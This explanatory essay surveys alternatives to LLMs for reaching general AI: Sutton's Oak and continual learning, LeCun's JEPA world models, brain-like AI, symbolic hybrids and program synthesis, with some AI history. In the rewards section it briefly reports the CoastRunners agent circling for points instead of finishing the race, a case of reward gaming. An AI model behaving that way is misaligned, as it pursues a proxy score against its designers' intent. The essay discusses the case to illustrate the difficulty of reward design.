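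The opposing view is the platonic representation hypothesis, in which networks' internal representations converge on the same description of reality as the networks grow and learn more tasks. If that is right, a large enough network with varied enough training would need little further learning in a new setting. Both hypotheses could be partly true. A network might need to learn physics and grammar only once, yet still lack information about a particular company's customers. The big world hypothesis is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish that such details must be stored in the weights, since a network could also look them up in an external source.

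### The Alberta Plan and Oak

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes twelve steps towards an agent of this kind. At every moment the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and chooses an action. It has no separate training period. The first six steps deal with learning continually from this experience, the next five add planning and abstraction, and the last tests whether the agent can make a person or another agent more capable.

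The first step replaces the single step size of the simplest training methods with a separate one for every weight:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + αᵢ × (y* − y) × xᵢ

Here y* is the correct answer, y is the agent's prediction, xᵢ is the input that the weight wᵢ multiplies, and αᵢ is that weight's own step size. The two-weight network that forgot part of task A shows why separate step sizes could help. In that network, w had to stay at 2 while v rose to 4, but ordinary training moved both equally. If w's step size were a hundredth of v's, training on task B would move w only to 2.04, and the error on A would rise to about 0.002 instead of 4.

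The hard part is knowing which weights to protect. IDBD, which Sutton published in 1992, raises a weight's step size when its recent corrections point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" if developers combine learned step sizes with a supply of new random units, as in continual backpropagation. Nobody has shown this in a network the size of a leading LLM. Javed thinks developers couldn't add these methods to a finished LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. They would have to train a new model from scratch, a bigger change than converting Llama into Hope.

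The eleventh step is Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill, made up of a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's abstract for a 2025 talk, describes how the agent develops abstractions in five stages. A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might go through them like this:

1. It builds a feature, "the door is open", by combining simpler signals from its camera.
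2. It sets itself the subproblem of getting the door open without giving up too much reward on the way.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem by trial and error.
4. It learns a model of the option's effects: opening the door takes 20 seconds and works 90% of the time.
5. It plans with that model.

Suppose the walk through the open door takes 30 seconds and the long way round takes 120. Trying the door first takes 20 + 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 59 seconds on average, so the robot should try the door first. If the robot makes ten movements a second, the successful route takes 500 movements, which is far too many to plan one at a time, but with options the plan has only two steps.

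All five stages run continually. The agent tracks how useful each feature, option and model has been and replaces the ones that don't help. New features can build on old ones, so "the door is open" might eventually contribute to "the parcel is delivered". The agent forms these concepts without a programmer choosing them, an ability Sutton thinks other proposals lack. According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he told a conference in Shanghai that a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" rather than simulate low-level physics.

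Oak is still mostly a design. The blogger galtay summarised a talk in which Sutton marked his progress on each part. Some parts seemed finished, others needed a solution to continual deep learning, and for others he had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Hu reports that in July 2026 Sutton said nobody could build Oak yet, and that general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

That month Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with Javed, as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since storing that many weights would probably take more power than that, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton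 argues that doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so a system that needed 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Five years would give only a tenfold improvement, and the calculation assumes that somebody could already run such a mind on 2,000 watts.

### What has learning from experience achieved?

The best evidence for Sutton's approach comes from DeepMind's work on the board game Go, led by David Silver, another of his former students. The first version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none, starting from random play and practising only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

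Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to repeat this for knowledge in general. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which is backing the company, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pre-training. In May 2026, a week after Ineffable emerged from secrecy, NVIDIA announced that it would help build the computing systems for this. A superlearner would be a much larger step than AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of Go are known exactly and a computer can easily play millions of games.

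Sutton makes a similar point. He told Sequoia Capital that in games and mathematics, researchers already know how each move changes the situation. He added that there were "no instances" of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it. That goes too far, because DeepMind's MuZero did this for Go, chess and Atari games in 2019. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered for itself, which is much easier to defend.

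*强化学习之父* (Jin, 2026) reports that Sutton also cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as evidence for learning from experience. But AlphaProof combined the learning method of Silver's game programs with a language model already trained on text, so it is better evidence for adding experience to text than for starting without text.

Some researchers have built agents that come closer to Sutton's ideal by learning from a single stream of experience. These streaming agents update their weights once after each observation, then discard the observation. Each update takes little arithmetic. An update with SAC, a standard method, takes more than 100 times as much as one with the streaming method in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But SAC can learn from the same experience many times, while a streaming agent can use it only once. Nilaksh, Clavaud and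 colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call such agents "notoriously sample-inefficient". They improved results on Atari games by also training the agent to predict its own future representations, and needed only a few ordinary processor cores.

Using streaming methods, real robots have learned from scratch to do simple tasks: an arm learned to reach for a target, and a robot vacuum cleaner learned to navigate. Walking on four legs and handling objects are harder to learn this way, so *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) first trains the robot in simulation and then uses streaming to adapt it. This fits Javed's position, which allows pre-training as long as learning continues afterwards. But these demonstrations are very small compared with an LLM finishing a week of programming work.

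In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that a lifelong learning agent should have, including long-term memory, a world model, planning at several levels and a fixed limit on computing power. They know of no published test in which a single agent had all ten, and they point out that success on separate tests doesn't show that the same agent could do everything at once. They don't claim that general AI would need all ten properties. Most of the researchers work for FractalBrain, a London company with an interest in this kind of research.

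### Slow experience and badly chosen rewards

A robot can only practise in real time, so three months of non-stop work would give it three months of experience. A single AlphaStar agent had about 1,100 years of experience playing StarCraft, more than 4,000 times as much, and StarCraft is simpler than an office. Most robots would also break long before the three months were over. Jin (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that Sutton's non-profit institute, Openmind, is working with a Chinese company on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, which aims to build robots that can survive months of trial and error.

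Sutton expects developers to copy an experienced agent instead of teaching each new one from the beginning, which helps a little. But the copies will learn different things, and combining their experience means pooling their data or merging their weights. Pooling data is close to what LLM developers already do. Oak also uses planning, so that an agent with a good model can practise in imagination. The agent must first learn that model from real experience, though, and an agent that practises with a bad one will learn the wrong lessons.

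Rewards are just as difficult. Sutton holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a total reward, but somebody still has to choose the reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's points as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. A reward for "managing a department well" would be much harder to write than one for winning a race.

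Oak might reduce the problem, because its agent would set most of its own subproblems and so learn something useful between rare rewards. Sutton suggests an internal reward for making progress in learning. A baby similarly examines a toy until she stops learning from it, then moves on. Rewarding progress is better than rewarding surprise, which would keep an agent watching television static for ever, because static never becomes predictable. But a reward for progress doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything people want it to know.

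LLMs also now use part of Sutton's programme, since they go through reinforcement learning after pre-training. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he argued in July 2026 that LLMs have no goals and no reward, and in June that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries. The first argument overlooks this reinforcement learning. The second looked much weaker by the end of November, when Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics does suit Sutton's own account of what today's methods can do, since a proof checker supplies both the rules and the reward. Even so, these results suggest that a system can start from human text and discover something new.

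His remaining complaint is that the learning stops. The coding tool Cursor is a partial exception. Javed acknowledges that it has updated the weights of its autocomplete model using data from its users. Each update pools the data of thousands of people or more, so one user can't teach the model something specific. That would require learning from a single stream of data, which Oak Lab says it can achieve but has not yet demonstrated on a large network.

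### Predicting what matters in a video

LeCun's approach avoids much of the delay because a network can process video far faster than a robot can act. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he, like Sutton, regards LLMs as a dead end. He disagrees with the developers of video generators mainly about what a network should predict. In a film of a tree on a windy day, nobody could predict the exact position of every leaf in the next frame, and a robot driving past doesn't need that information. A network that predicts pixels has to try to predict the leaves anyway.

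LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the video instead. An encoder, E, turns a clip into lists of numbers that describe its contents. Training hides parts of the clip and asks a second network, P, to predict the numbers for the hidden parts. In the video version, V-JEPA, the error is the average of

| P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

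Here x is the clip with parts hidden, m indicates which parts are hidden and y is the complete clip. E′ is a slowly changing average of past versions of E. If E represents a tree as "leaves moving, trunk still", P can be right without predicting where each leaf is.

Training can also reduce the error to zero in a useless way. If E gave the numbers (0, 0, 0) for every clip, P could always predict (0, 0, 0) and never be wrong. Researchers call this collapse. A JEPA is at risk because it produces its own targets, unlike an LLM, whose targets are real words that the network can't change.

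V-JEPA relies on E′ to avoid collapse. Each training step adjusts E and P but treats the output of E′ as fixed, so it can't reduce the error by moving the prediction and the target towards each other. This usually works, though a constant output would still have an error of zero. Another remedy makes collapse expensive. VICReg, an earlier method from LeCun's group, adds a penalty for each number in the representation:

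penalty = λ × max(0, 1 − s)

The standard deviation s measures how much the number varies across examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a collapsed network s is 0, so the penalty is the full λ. A second penalty discourages several numbers from carrying the same information. In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed LeJEPA, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction and doesn't need the slowly changing copy.

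A network that avoids collapse can still keep the wrong information. In workshop videos, for example, the colour of the wall varies between clips but is easy to predict within one. A representation could pass the variation test by recording the wall and leaving out a small, easily missed screw. Only testing the network on real tasks can show whether it has kept the information that matters.

### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

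The largest well-documented test is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist until late 2025. The network trained on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as much as a four-year-old child has seen while awake. With further training for each test, it identified hand movements such as pushing or dropping an object with 77.3% accuracy. In kitchen videos, its five best guesses about what the person would do next included the right action 39.7% of the time. That was the best result yet reported on this test, but it also shows that the model was far from understanding everyday life.

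Meta then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. To plan, the model encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, then predicts the outcome of many possible sequences of movements. It selects the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the goal. The arm makes the first movement of that sequence, and the process repeats with a new image.

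The method worked on robot arms in two laboratories, with no reward and no training data from either lab. Meta reported that the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data. It also addresses the complaint that learning from experience is slow, since more than 99.99% of the video came from watching rather than acting. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the approach as a shift from reconstructing every detail to learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant.

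But a person had to supply intermediate pictures for these tasks, such as one of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination. In doing so, the person divided the task into subproblems, which Sutton wants Oak to learn to do. Meta also released three tests of physical understanding. People scored between 85% and 95% on them, and V-JEPA 2 did noticeably worse.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has added little public evidence so far. Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine with partners but appears not to have published a robot result to compare with Meta's. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that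 papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported training models to predict representations but found that current models were still brittle.

### LLMs with cameras and arms

LeCun's programme faces strong competition from systems that keep the LLM and add video and robot data. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by training a model that had already learned from web text and images to output robot movements as if they were words. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for an earlier robot model without the web training. A robot can learn from text what a cup is for, though not how it feels to hold. Later robot models use the same approach, including those that forgot earlier tasks when researchers didn't replay the old training data.

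Generative world models are competing too. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, which generates what a scene will look like next. The company says the model keeps improving with more computing power and can turn video of real places into simulations for training robots. A speaker from AMI Labs argued in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over such models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. That is plausible for planning, where generating every visual detail wastes time. But a generated video lets people see what the model predicts, and pixels provide a training target that can't collapse.

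JEPA could also become part of an LLM. Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system, with about 8 billion weights, scored 84.0 on a test of questions about videos, the best result at that size. V-JEPA 2's encoder is itself a transformer that learns by backpropagation. LeCun could be right about video even if his method is mainly used to help LLMs understand it.

### What would count as overtaking LLMs?

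A fair test of LeCun's programme would give a JEPA system and an LLM-based robot model the same arms, the same hours of robot data and the same computing power. Given only the final goal, both would then do household jobs of several dozen steps in homes that neither had seen. The JEPA system would have to win clearly and increase its lead as both systems got larger. Even this would show only that it was better at physical work. General AI also has to write contracts and do research, so the same kind of model would have to plan with abstract ideas that can't be filmed.

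A test of Sutton's programme should last for months. An Oak agent with limited memory would enter an unfamiliar world with no resets, alongside two others, an LLM agent with good notes and a copy of the Oak agent with its learning switched off. Meinert and colleagues propose a small persistent game world for such experiments, though a convincing result would need something closer to a real job. The Oak agent might well start far behind. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than LLMs before they do better, so a loss in the first month would be little evidence against them. Evidence for the programme would be an Oak agent that is still getting better at new tasks in the sixth month, after the LLM agent has stopped improving.

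## Would copying the brain or adding symbolic reasoning work better?

The human brain is the one system everybody agrees has general intelligence, so an obvious way to look for a better learning method is to find out how the brain learns. Steven Byrnes expects someone to manage this eventually. Gary Marcus and François Chollet would instead add explicit symbols, rules and programs to neural networks, which programmers already understand well. Hybrids of networks and symbols have worked for years, while the brain-like AI Byrnes describes doesn't exist yet.

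### The cortex as proof

Byrnes bases his argument in *Foom & Doom 1* on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts with random connections and works in much the same way whether it handles vision, language or movement. People use their cortex to found companies and invent sciences, so some algorithm can do these things. Byrnes thinks LLMs never will, and concludes that there is a better algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

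He doesn't expect LLMs to stop improving. In a June 2026 note to the earlier essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he compares them to chess engines, where each new version easily beats the last but still only plays chess.

The genome limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections, about 25,000 for every bit. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one, and most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But 750 megabytes can hold a very large program, so the genome could still encode a learning algorithm with hundreds of special-purpose parts.

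Those parts matter because evolution may have supplied much of what looks like learning. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth, so genes can provide skills. On this view, a brain resembles a system that has already trained for millions of lifetimes, and programmers would have to reproduce the results of that training. Byrnes rejects this view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's layout and settings, but thinks a small team could match the tuning by trial and error. His best evidence is that people used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

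That is a good answer to the idea that evolution built particular skills into us, but a weaker one if evolution gave us more general help, such as curiosity or an urge to copy other people. Byrnes also points out that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. This both supports his argument and weakens it, because chimpanzees have much the same kind of cortex and don't do science, so brain size, social drives or culture must matter too. People anatomically like us lived for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed. A brain-like AI could start with our libraries, but it might need some of a child's drives to make good use of them.

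### Can researchers find the algorithm?

The brain's existence proves that a method for producing general intelligence is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories about what its layers do contradict one another. He proposes that a theory is correct and complete only if a simulation based on it could do everything the cortex can do, but existing simulations are toy models. Mapping the brain's connections isn't enough. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but a wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change when an animal learns.

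A common objection is that somebody would already have found a much better method, given how much money it would make. Byrnes admits that valuable ideas seldom go unnoticed for long. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which has more of its wood where players hit the ball. These examples give him little support, because few people were looking for those ideas, whereas neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison, because nobody could have produced one until physicists understood the nucleus. A similar gap in understanding could be delaying AI.

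Byrnes adds that even a simple answer can take a long time to find. He says researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed an elegant framework for it. So much money and effort has gone into AI that an easily discovered trick probably would have been found already, but this is weaker evidence against a method that depends on a missing piece of neuroscience.

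Some researchers think the important discovery has already been made. In the comments on the essay, one critic points out that several alternatives to the transformer match it but don't greatly exceed it, and concludes that most gains come from scale. The critic also quotes Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who works on AI, as writing that today's models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another commenter, who has modelled deeper parts of the brain, thinks the cortex and the transformer both build a large predictive model, and that LLMs lack whatever those deeper parts do. If so, developers could add the missing functions to an LLM.

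*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* instead attributes the brain's efficiency to a huge network that makes large adjustments while learning from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of experiences. Deep learning could copy this without a new kind of algorithm, but it would need enormous networks, whereas Byrnes expects much smaller ones to be enough.

### Could one graphics card be enough?

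Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could run on one consumer graphics processor, and that a similar machine could train it from scratch. He starts with the signals that pass through the brain's connections:

100 trillion connections × 0.1 to 1 signal per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second

He counts one arithmetic operation per signal, so the brain performs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes thinks the requirement could be 100 times lower still, though he doesn't justify that number. He expects some reduction because a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. Researchers who understood the brain's method could likewise skip most of the biology.

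In 2023 Byrnes put the chance that such a card could run human-level AI at human speed, after several years of work on efficiency, at 75%. That estimate doesn't cover training, and expecting a single card to do that too looks optimistic. Twenty years of experience at 10¹⁴ operations a second, his upper limit for the brain, comes to 6.3 × 10²² operations. That is about 1/300 of the computing power used to train GPT-4, but the card would need 24 years. Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform at most about 1.2 × 10²² operations in that time, which would be enough only if the brain uses no more than a fifth of his upper limit.

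Memory is a bigger problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes. If every connection stored one byte, the total would be 100 terabytes, enough to fill more than 4,000 cards. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports that the AI researcher Jacob Cannell expects training to take about 1,000 graphics processors, mainly because of memory. Byrnes kept his odds, but he lists a mistaken memory estimate among his doubts. He considers it even more likely that researchers would miss one of the principles that make the brain efficient and compensate with more computation.

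Even Cannell's figure is much smaller than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a leading LLM. If either man is roughly right, a brain-like method would take little time to scale up, and the main obstacle would be discovering it.

### Why Byrnes expects an abrupt change

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will look irrelevant until shortly before it surpasses people at almost everything. He estimates that the last stretch will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two years. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, whereas a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, much as AlphaZero began with random moves. He expects that reaching a skilled human level will be the hard part, and that more training would then take the system well past it.

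Children show what learning without much imitation can achieve. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created one of their own. An LLM that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't do that.

Because of LLMs, a new system also attracts little money or attention until it can do something they can't. Byrnes adds that once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, about 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details.

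Ryan Greenblatt replied that a worse version would come first. It would probably run on a large cluster, and developers could combine it with an LLM or train it on human examples, so its abilities would merge more gradually into existing trends. A simple core idea doesn't guarantee fast progress. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took years to develop. Programs for chess and Go also spent years within the range of human players. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

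Evolution is another reason to expect useful intermediate stages. It works in small steps, so each improvement to the brain must have helped some animal. If intelligence needed 20 innovations, a system with the first ten should already be useful. A commenter replied that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until the last piece is in. This is possible, but researchers don't have to copy the human brain first. A robot that could explore and learn as well as a rat couldn't found a company, but it would do things that LLMs can't and would attract a great deal of attention.

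### What have brain-derived systems achieved?

Researchers have successfully used individual ideas from neuroscience in deep learning. Studies of the visual cortex inspired the convolutional networks that made image recognition practical, and elastic weight consolidation imitates the way some connections in the brain become harder to change. Complete designs based on the cortex are much less advanced.

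The best-documented recent attempt is Monty, from the Thousand Brains Project, a Californian research group that follows a theory by Jeff Hawkins. The theory holds that every column of the cortex builds its own models of objects by combining sensory input with the sensor's movements. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests Monty on simulated household objects. Monty senses only a small patch at a time, like a person exploring a mug with one fingertip. The researchers supply the object's identity and orientation. For each observation, Monty stores a position on the object, the direction and curve of the surface there, and features such as colour. These stored points make up its model of the object.

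To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of guesses about what it is, how it is turned and which part the sensor is on. After each movement it works out where the sensor should now be on each guessed object, then updates the guess's score:

new score = old score + surface match + feature match

Suppose Monty starts by sensing a smooth, curved side that could belong to a mug or a soup tin. When it moves a few centimetres and meets a handle, the mug's score rises and the tin's falls. A poor surface match can lower a score but a different colour can't, so Monty can recognise a red mug after learning a blue one. Several modules can also vote on which object it is.

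Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty generalises well and learns quickly, continually and with little computation. It can avoid forgetting more easily because it keeps a separate model for each object and uses the researchers' labels to choose which one to update. This is close to giving each task its own module, which works for mugs and tins but would be hard to apply to office work. According to the theory, the same kind of map also represents ideas in mathematics and society, but tests on household objects provide no evidence of that.

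*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty as a "simple, first-generation implementation". Monty was still at the research stage in spring 2026. The Thousand Brains Project's quarterly review, *2026/04* (2026), lists a working prototype in the physics simulator MuJoCo and better "compositional" modelling of objects that contain other objects, such as a mug with a logo. By Byrnes's test, Monty is a long way from a complete theory of the cortex. Its lists of points in explicit coordinates are more like a robot's map than a deep network, which brings it closer to what Marcus wants.

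### Marcus's case for symbols

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something, and a symbolic rule applies to every case of the right kind. Given the rule x = y + 2, a program can find x whether y is 12 or a 40-digit number that nobody has written down before. A network that learns addition from examples may do well on numbers similar to those examples and badly on others. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued that general AI will need both methods, because networks are good at recognising patterns and symbols are good for exact reasoning.

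Marcus argued that people have recorded much of the world's knowledge in symbols, so making a system relearn it from scratch is wasteful. He added that networks at the time struggled even with arithmetic, and that programmers can formally check symbolic systems, while how a network reaches its answers is hard to inspect. He didn't want symbols alone, which had done poorly at recognising images and speech.

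One of his examples was a 2021 contest in *NetHack*, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. Another was AlphaGo, a hybrid that needed both a network to suggest promising moves and a search program to follow their consequences through the rules of Go.

The standard reply is Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that computation has usually worked better, and asks whose knowledge should count. LLMs complicate the lesson because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. The lesson is also a better argument against hand-written expertise than against symbols, because search through explicit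 positions was essential in two of its examples, chess and Go.

### Searching for a program

Chollet combines the two approaches differently. In 2025 he launched Ndea, a company he founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, to pursue program synthesis. Given a few examples, the system looks for a short program that explains them. A puzzle with lists of numbers shows how this works:

| Input | Output |
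|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 4, 6 |
| 5, 4, 9, 1 | 8, 10, 18 |
| 7, 2, 6 | ? |

Suppose the search can use ten operations: sort, reverse, add 1, subtract 1, double, square, drop the first number, drop the last, keep the even numbers and keep the odd ones. No program of one or two steps fits. "Drop the first, add 1, double" fits the first example, since 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, then 2, 3, then 4, 6. But it turns the second example into 10, 20, 4. "Sort, drop the first, double" fits both and gives the answer 12, 14. The doubling can come at any point in this program, so three of the 1,000 three-step programs work. A random search would take about 250 attempts on average to find one.

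Longer programs soon make this hopeless:

| Steps | Programs with 10 operations | Programs with 150 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.4 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 11 trillion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 5.8 × 10²¹ |

A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 180,000 years to try everything in the bottom right-hand cell.

A neural network can guide the search by first estimating from the examples how likely each operation is. The outputs in the puzzle are short, in order and all even, so a trained network might give "sort" and "double" a probability of 30% each, "drop the first" 20%, and the other seven operations 20% between them. The search multiplies the probabilities of a program's steps and tries the most likely programs first. The eight programs that use only "sort" and "double" come first, at 2.7% each. The next twelve, at 1.8% each, include all three solutions,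 so the search succeeds within 18 attempts. The network only needs to guess because the computer checks every program it tries exactly.

The system can also save useful combinations. If "sort, then drop the first" becomes an eleventh operation, the solution has two steps, and there are only 121 two-step programs to try. DreamCoder, a system from 2021, built up a library this way while training a network to guide its search. Chollet wants Ndea's system to do the same across many kinds of problems, so that each solution makes later ones easier. This would be a form of the cumulative learning that LLMs lack.

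However, the network's guidance comes from experience, so guided search can be slower than blind search if a new puzzle needs an operation to which the network assigns a very low probability. Someone also has to choose the initial operations, and a poor choice may prevent the search from finding the right program. There may be no short program for recognising a face or judging whether a letter is tactful, which is why Chollet wants to keep deep learning as well.

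LLMs are good at guiding a search for programs. In 2024 Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each of Chollet's grid puzzles and test them on the puzzle's examples. This solved about half of a public set of the puzzles, far more than the model could solve by answering directly. Later models did better without a separate search program, and in December 2024 Chollet suggested that OpenAI's o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language.

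### Do LLMs that write code prove Marcus right?

When someone asks an AI assistant to add up 5,000 invoices, its neural network can interpret a vague request and write a short program, which ordinary symbolic software then runs to produce an exact total. In 2025 Marcus claimed that models that run code this way had vindicated him.

Results in geometry are strong evidence for his view. DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic program that works out everything that follows from a diagram. When the program can't find a proof, the model suggests a new point or line. On a set of 30 olympiad problems, the program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the model's help.

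Another case is the proof checker, ordinary symbolic software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a research version of Claude improved a longstanding result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote both the proof and a version for a computer to check.

But LLMs learned to write programs and proofs through ordinary training, without anyone building symbols into the network. They run these on separate software, as a human programmer would. They also became much better at exact reasoning without tools. DeepMind's systems needed a proof checker and a geometry program to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary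 language. This progress is evidence against Marcus's suggestion in 2022 that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hybrid. Marcus counted AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, because of how it represents three-dimensional structure. That standard is so loose that almost any successful system would support him. Symbolic software also helps train models that later run without it, since reinforcement learning often relies on programs that check answers. Marcus was right that exact symbolic tools would make networks more capable and reliable, but if he meant that developers would have to stop using an ordinary network as the core of the system, he has been wrong so far.

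LLMs can also save the programs they write, which gives them a library somewhat like Chollet's. Voyager, a 2023 agent based on GPT-4, did this in the game *Minecraft* and used old programs to build more complicated ones. A saved program is more reliable than a written note because the computer runs it the same way every time and the model doesn't have to interpret it. But saving programs is a weak substitute for learning, because the model can use a program without understanding it. A model that had never seen linear algebra could call a program to find eigenvectors without understanding what an eigenvector is or when a new problem needs one.

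## How long did earlier changes of approach in AI take?

The main approach to AI has changed several times since the 1950s, so past changes give a rough idea of how long another might take. Each involved a wait between the publication of an idea and a result that convinced outsiders, then a second wait between that result and wide adoption. In the four changes described here, the first wait ranged from almost nothing to 23 years. The second was about two years in the three most recent.

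### From perceptrons to symbolic AI

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the first important papers on the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. A basic perceptron has one layer of adjustable weights. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In a demonstration that year, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that this perceptron couldn't have told those squares from triangles of about the same size, because it compared images only by how much they overlapped. The US Navy, which funded the research, reportedly expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious.

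The rival approach, symbolic AI, had an impressive early result. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved dozens of theorems from a standard work on mathematical logic.

Popular histories often say that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert killed off neural networks in 1969 with their book *Perceptrons*, which proved that single-layer networks had severe limits. The simplest example is a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t:

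- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t can't be below 0.
- With one input on, the answer should be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t.
- With both on, the answer should be "no", so w₁ + w₂ can't be greater than t.

But if each weight is greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative. The last condition therefore fails whatever the weights. A second layer solves the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good method for training one. Minsky and Papert also doubted that more layers would help. Olazaran stresses that this was an intuitive judgement, not a proof, although many researchers took the book as a verdict on all neural networks.

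By then most of the field had already moved to symbolic AI. Newell later wrote that the shift was essentially complete by 1965. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), provided about 75% of the country's AI funding for ten years from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres that favoured symbolic AI. Those centres also had the best access to digital computers, while a leading neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had no computer for simulations until 1964. The two sides never competed on a shared test. Theorem provers and perceptrons did different things, so researchers had to judge which abilities mattered more.

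### Why backpropagation took until 1986

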